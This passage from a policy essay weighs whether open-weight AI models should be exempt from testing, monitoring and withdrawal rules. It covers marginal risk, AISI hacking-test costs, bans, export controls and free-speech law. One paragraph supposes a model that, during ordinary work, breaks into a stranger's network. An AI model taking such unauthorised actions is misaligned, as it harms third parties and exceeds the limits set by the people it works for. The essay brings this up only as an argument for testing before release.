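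Cost raises a similar problem. A developer whose model barely crosses the line may have to pay for the same tests as one whose model is far above it, although its model probably poses less danger. But a test is also most informative near the line, because that is where nobody can guess the result. The computing need not be expensive. AISI estimated that one run of GLM-5.2 through its simulated attack cost about $46, so the ten runs it made would cost:

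10 × $46 = $460

Experts still have to build the simulated network, and worst-case tests require fine-tuning, so the full cost is much higher. A regulator could reduce that cost by starting with cheap tests and requiring the expensive ones only if a model does well on those, much as Meta does with its own hacking tests. Closed developers near the threshold would need the same relief.

### If a similar model is already public

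The most persuasive reply, based on marginal risk itself, is that testing a new model may protect nobody if anyone can already download one that is just as dangerous. NTIA accepted part of this argument when it counted only risks beyond those of weights already in circulation. But it added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

Whether two models are similar is a question for testing, and equal scores don't settle it. The price of using a model matters too. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with the closed Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, someone with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model:

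$12.50 ÷ $0.28 ≈ 45

A new open model that was only as skilled as existing ones but much cheaper to run would still add risk, because criminals could use it to attack many more targets.

Even if a developer shows that its open model adds nothing in skill, price or ease of modification, the same defense applies to a closed model that adds nothing. It applies more strongly to the closed model, since a criminal has little reason to struggle with filters and account checks when an equally good model is free to download. The US export rule of January 2025 followed this logic by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one.

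Uren (2026) applied a similar argument to a closed model in a cybersecurity newsletter published by Lawfare. In his June headline, he claimed that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about Anthropic's Mythos moot. The reasoning is consistent, but the facts did not yet support it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out that month, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

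A rule based on this reply would exempt any model that adds nothing to what is already public, whether its weights are open or closed. It would not have exempted GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than earlier open models, but it might exempt a later model that only matched GLM-5.3. Regulators would have to periodically review such models together, or small differences in skill and price could add up unnoticed.

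Even this exemption should cover only tests for misuse. Accidents depend on how a model behaves during ordinary work, and a model that behaves carelessly is no safer because an equally skilled one exists. If a company replaces a reliable model with one that is no better at hacking but more prone to breaking into a stranger's network, accidents become more likely even though criminals gain nothing.

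## Whether rules can bind weights that are public

One argument for exemptions doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. It is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and developers can't recall weights that other people have copied or monitor how those people use them. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter, who support open weights, conceded that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

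The principle is old. Roman lawyers held that there is no obligation to do the impossible, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), listed demanding the impossible among eight ways of failing to make law. Applied to open weights, the argument runs:

1. A duty binds people only if they can fulfil it.
2. Once weights are public, their developer can't recall the copies or monitor the users.
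3. Therefore the developer has no duty to recall the copies or monitor the users.
4. Therefore open-weight models should be exempt from rules that bind closed ones.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth goes too far because most of the duties in question don't involve recalling or monitoring anything.

### Duties before and after publication

| Duty | When the developer has to act | What it can still do after publication | Does impossibility excuse it? |
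|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Before release, with later updates | Everything | No |
| Testing before release | Before release | Test again, though too late to stop the release | No |
| Securing the weights | Until publication | Nothing, but there is no secret left to protect | The duty has ended |
| Monitoring use | After release | Watch customers of its own service | Yes, for copies that others run |
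| Reporting incidents | Before and after release | Report its own accidents and any it hears about | Only for incidents it can't know of |
| Withdrawal | After release | Stop distributing the model, warn users, publish a correction | Yes, for copies already downloaded |

The main exemptions in Europe and the United States cover other duties. The EU exempts developers of open models from writing technical documents and appointing a representative, and the White House reportedly leaves open models out of a review before release. Developers of open models can do all of these things, so neither exemption can be justified on the grounds that compliance is impossible.

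Even where a duty has become impossible to meet, the developer made it so by publishing the weights. A company that must keep its accounts for seven years can't escape the duty by shredding them, because the duty forbids shredding. A duty to be able to switch a model off could likewise forbid publishing its weights. This rule would be coherent, but legislators would have to defend it as a ban on open weights. Legislators who don't want a ban can limit the duty to copies the developer controls, as California's did with SB 1047.

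Someone else may also be able to do what the developer can't. *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with road safety, where each rule applies to whoever controls that part of the problem. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, likewise says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with abuse. A monitoring duty could therefore apply to the companies that host Muse Spark Open instead of to Meta, though it would miss people who run their own copies.

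### Reaching the copies

A government that reviews models before release seldom has to track down copies. If an American developer's model fails the review, regulators can enforce an order not to publish it, because the developer is a company with offices, staff and a bank account. The hard cases are models published in defiance of an order, models from abroad, and models that prove dangerous only after release.

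MacCarthy accepts that a review has no teeth unless the government can restrict models that fail it. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because published weights "are shared globally in minutes". For a large model, minutes is a little fast. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights would take up about 408 gigabytes in a compressed format that uses half a byte for each. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, the download would take:

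408 × 8 ÷ 1 = 3,264 seconds ≈ 54 minutes

Still, an order that arrived the next morning would come too late to stop the first copies.

MacCarthy replies that criminals would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban can apply to all these companies. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards.

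He is probably right about ordinary companies, but his claim about criminals is too strong. Files can also spread over BitTorrent, and Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers. A criminal who wanted to attack thousands of networks at once would need far more hardware, and renting it would risk getting caught. But a cloud company doesn't automatically know which model a customer is running. It could compare files with a list of banned ones, but a little fine-tuning changes the weights, so the file would no longer match exactly. Looking for similar files instead would mean inspecting customers' private files.

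Partial enforcement can still be worthwhile, though the number of people it stops exaggerates its value. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a banned model. Of these, 950 are casual users, each with a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 50 are determined criminals, each with a 4% chance. Without the ban, the expected number of serious incidents is:

(950 × 0.1%) + (50 × 4%) = 2.95

If the ban stops 90% of the casual users and 20% of the criminals, the number becomes:

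(95 × 0.1%) + (40 × 4%) ≈ 1.7

The ban stops 865 of the 1,000 people but prevents only about 43% of the harm. Whether that is enough depends on how much honest users lose, and they would lose almost all the benefit because they would obey the ban.

### What a ban would involve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers differ because "ban" can refer to several measures:

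- An order not to publish binds the developer, and works only before release.
- A takedown order binds download sites, and leaves existing copies in use.
- A ban on hosting binds cloud companies, and misses people with their own hardware.
- A ban on possession binds everyone, and would require the police to search private computers.

According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, officials have considered narrower measures against Chinese models, including a national emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions, a ban on use in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and disclosure requirements. The ban on government use is the easiest to enforce because it applies only to the government's own systems, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

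A takedown order also affects people outside the country that issues it. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to delete a model, a hospital in Kenya that had not downloaded it might lose access. Governments that value open weights because no supplier can withdraw them would then have a reason to keep their own copies, which would make the next takedown less effective.

Export controls raise the same timing problem. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues that developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where a government can block a whole supply by controlling a few suppliers.

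The clearest point of control is the developer's own server before release. After release, anyone can copy the weights, so an export control on the published file would have little effect. Hardware remains scarce because few companies can make advanced chips. An article in Just Security points out that controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

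Even a closed model is hard to withhold from foreigners alone. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, Khawam recounts, the company couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The government lifted the controls almost three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign of how hard the controls were to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But it may equally show that a government can get concessions from a developer that still controls its model.

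### Guns, films and files

MacCarthy compares the impossibility argument to the slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." He writes that governments have banned guns anyway and that the bans improved public safety. They also ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people break those laws.

The comparison does refute one version of the argument, the objection that criminals will evade the rule. The same objection would defeat almost every criminal law. Defenders of an open-weight exemption would also have to accept it for closed models, since criminals steal weights and get around filters.

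The gun example is much weaker evidence that a ban on weights would work. Each gun has to be manufactured and carried across a border, and the police can seize it, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. According to a commentary on Chinese technology in the newsletter polispandit, the bans that work best are on physical objects and market access. The United States' ban on TikTok worked for a weekend while app stores complied, until the president suspended it. The commentary attributes that failure to a lack of will, which suggests that a ban on software can work while the companies that distribute it cooperate.

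Copyright is a closer comparison, because films, like weights, are files. In 2000, film studios asked a federal court in New York to stop a magazine from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The magazine argued that an order would be futile because the program was already all over the internet. The judge admitted that this troubled him but issued the order anyway, and an appeals court upheld it in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The program remained easy to find. A ban that some people get around may be enough to keep most customers paying for films, but evasion matters far more when the aim is to prevent a few very harmful attacks.

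Child sexual abuse material also differs from model weights in having no legitimate users, so a platform can delete every copy it finds without harming anyone. A model that can attack a network can usually also help to defend one. The July letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, objects to the argument that the way to stop a bad person with a dangerous model is to give good people the same model. He considers equal access bad, because defenders need a better model before attackers get one. That favours delaying an open release while defenders prepare. A government can enforce a delay far more easily than a recall.

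### Developers in other countries

MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is companies and customers outside American jurisdiction. If Meta has to test its models and Moonshot doesn't, a domestic rule may burden American companies while criminals download Moonshot's model, Kimi.

Encryption offers a precedent. In the 1990s, United States export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) describes buying a CD of OpenBSD, a free operating system, which arrived in Sri Lanka with a T-shirt that had the complete source code of an encryption program printed on the back. A programmer had written that code in Germany, where the American controls did not apply. Weeraman argues that because strong encryption was available abroad, the controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers.

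Similarly, in June 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the directive against Anthropic, according to a commentary in Lawfare. According to an August article in Just Security, export controls still impose costs in fields such as chipmaking equipment, but it is doubtful that they can determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world.

Foreign competition reduces what a domestic rule can achieve. A criminal who wanted the most capable open model in December 2026 would probably have chosen Kimi K3.1 Pro over Ergo, the best American one, so keeping Ergo off the internet would have prevented little misuse. Testing Ergo could still have prevented accidents at companies that use it.

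But this is a poor argument for exempting only open models. Chinese models compete with both Anthropic's closed products and Meta's open ones, and a month's review would delay either company's release. To be consistent, defenders would have to ask for lighter rules for all American developers. They could reply that a hospital needing to run a model on its own machines can't switch to a closed one, so it would choose a Chinese open model if the American one were late. That is a reason to make the review quick, and perhaps to help American developers pay for it.

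Rules can also reach some foreign developers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving away weights and selling services around them, much as Huawei built its position in telecoms. A company following this strategy would lose sales if a government shut it out of a large market. MacCarthy's proposal to make compliance with safety rules a condition of selling in the United States would therefore put some pressure on such a company, though less on a developer that only posts files and doesn't seek American customers.

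Developers may face rules at home too. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks China hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for making AI secure and controllable, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on development and security. MacCarthy hopes for cooperation, since the two countries already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. An agreement on testing before release would be easier to reach than one on recalling models worldwide, because each government can require its own companies to test.

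### Why export law exempts what is published

American export rules generally exempt published information, and the January 2025 rule on model weights did the same. This looks odd if the only concern is danger, because a developer would have needed a licence to send a very large model's weights to one laboratory in a restricted country, but not to post the same weights publicly.

The explanation is partly practical, since a government gains little by forbidding people to send abroad what anyone abroad can already read. It is also partly a matter of principle. Science depends on open exchange, and requiring permission to publish is a prior restraint, a limit on speech imposed before anyone has spoken, which American courts view with particular suspicion.

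Officials did not always exempt published software. In the 1990s they controlled encryption software even after publication, and two academics sued. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein* that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The panel found that the system gave officials too much discretion and the courts too little chance to check them. The court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

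Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing them but needed a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left open whether the government could restrict such code and sent the case back, so judges could still weigh what the programs do against Junger's freedom to publish them.

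The encryption cases protect less than supporters of open weights sometimes suggest. *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, *Junger* allows some regulation, and both concerned code that people can read. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) relies on that last point, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Printing Muse Spark Open at 1,000 numbers to a page would take 816 million pages, and nobody could learn the information stored in the model by reading them.

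Lawyers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects open weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to NTIA, argues that it limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. An article in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Any restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. The article still accepts that governments can regulate AI systems.

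Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. This is sensible because the system would have a better chance of surviving if the courts decide that weights are speech, and developers would still have had some protection against arbitrary officials if the courts decide otherwise.

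The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and bear the burden of proof if it wanted to stop a film. Courts also expect clear standards. The White House framework would do badly as a licensing system because its threshold is classified and it reportedly leaves "national security risk" undefined. Its formally voluntary status may keep it out of court, but this objection gets stronger if the framework works more like a licence in practice.

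### Whether free speech excuses testing

A right to publish model weights doesn't automatically exempt a developer from testing them first, just as a chemist who may publish results must still follow laboratory safety rules. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answers are poorly described as messages from one person to another, because its makers may reject the opinions it gives. The article grants that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment, so whether a testing law is constitutional may depend on what it requires.

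A law that requires a developer to test a model for hacking ability and keep the results, but then lets it do as it likes, doesn't stop it from publishing anything. If the law also requires it to publish the results, the developer might complain of compelled speech, but courts often allow laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. A required 30-day wait before publishing the model is more like a prior restraint, although a short one. A requirement to get approval first is the most vulnerable to legal challenge and needs the protections that Vagle recommends.

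The published-information exclusion in export law doesn't cover the testing stage either, because a model under test is not yet public. The old encryption dispute ended in a similar compromise. From 2000, people could post encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

Free speech is therefore a reason to treat an order against publishing weights differently from an order against offering a closed model through an API. It gives little support to exempting open-weight models from testing or documentation. The argument also rests on American constitutional law, so it can't settle what the EU should do, although Europeans have their own free expression laws and could raise a similar objection to a licence.

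### If enforcement improved

Nobody can be required to do the impossible, but what is impossible for a developer can change. If a government could find and delete every copy of a model, the developer could recall a dangerous model with the government's help, so impossibility would no longer excuse it from a duty of withdrawal. The same would be true of a duty to monitor if cloud companies and chipmakers developed reliable ways to tell which model a machine was running.

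The argument from foreign developers is also practical. It would weaken if China required the same tests as the United States, and it would no longer apply to misuse if both countries could keep models that fail those tests off the internet. Until then, it is a reason to expect less from domestic rules and to negotiate with other countries. A government should reconsider the argument whenever another country changes its rules.

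The objection to licensing publication would grow stronger if a government could delete every copy of a model. Today, a wrongly banned model will probably survive because somebody will keep a copy. With the power to delete them all, a government could suppress a model permanently, perhaps because it answered questions about a minister too freely. Courts would have more reason to insist on clear standards and a quick hearing before officials used that power, but a developer could still run safety tests before publishing.
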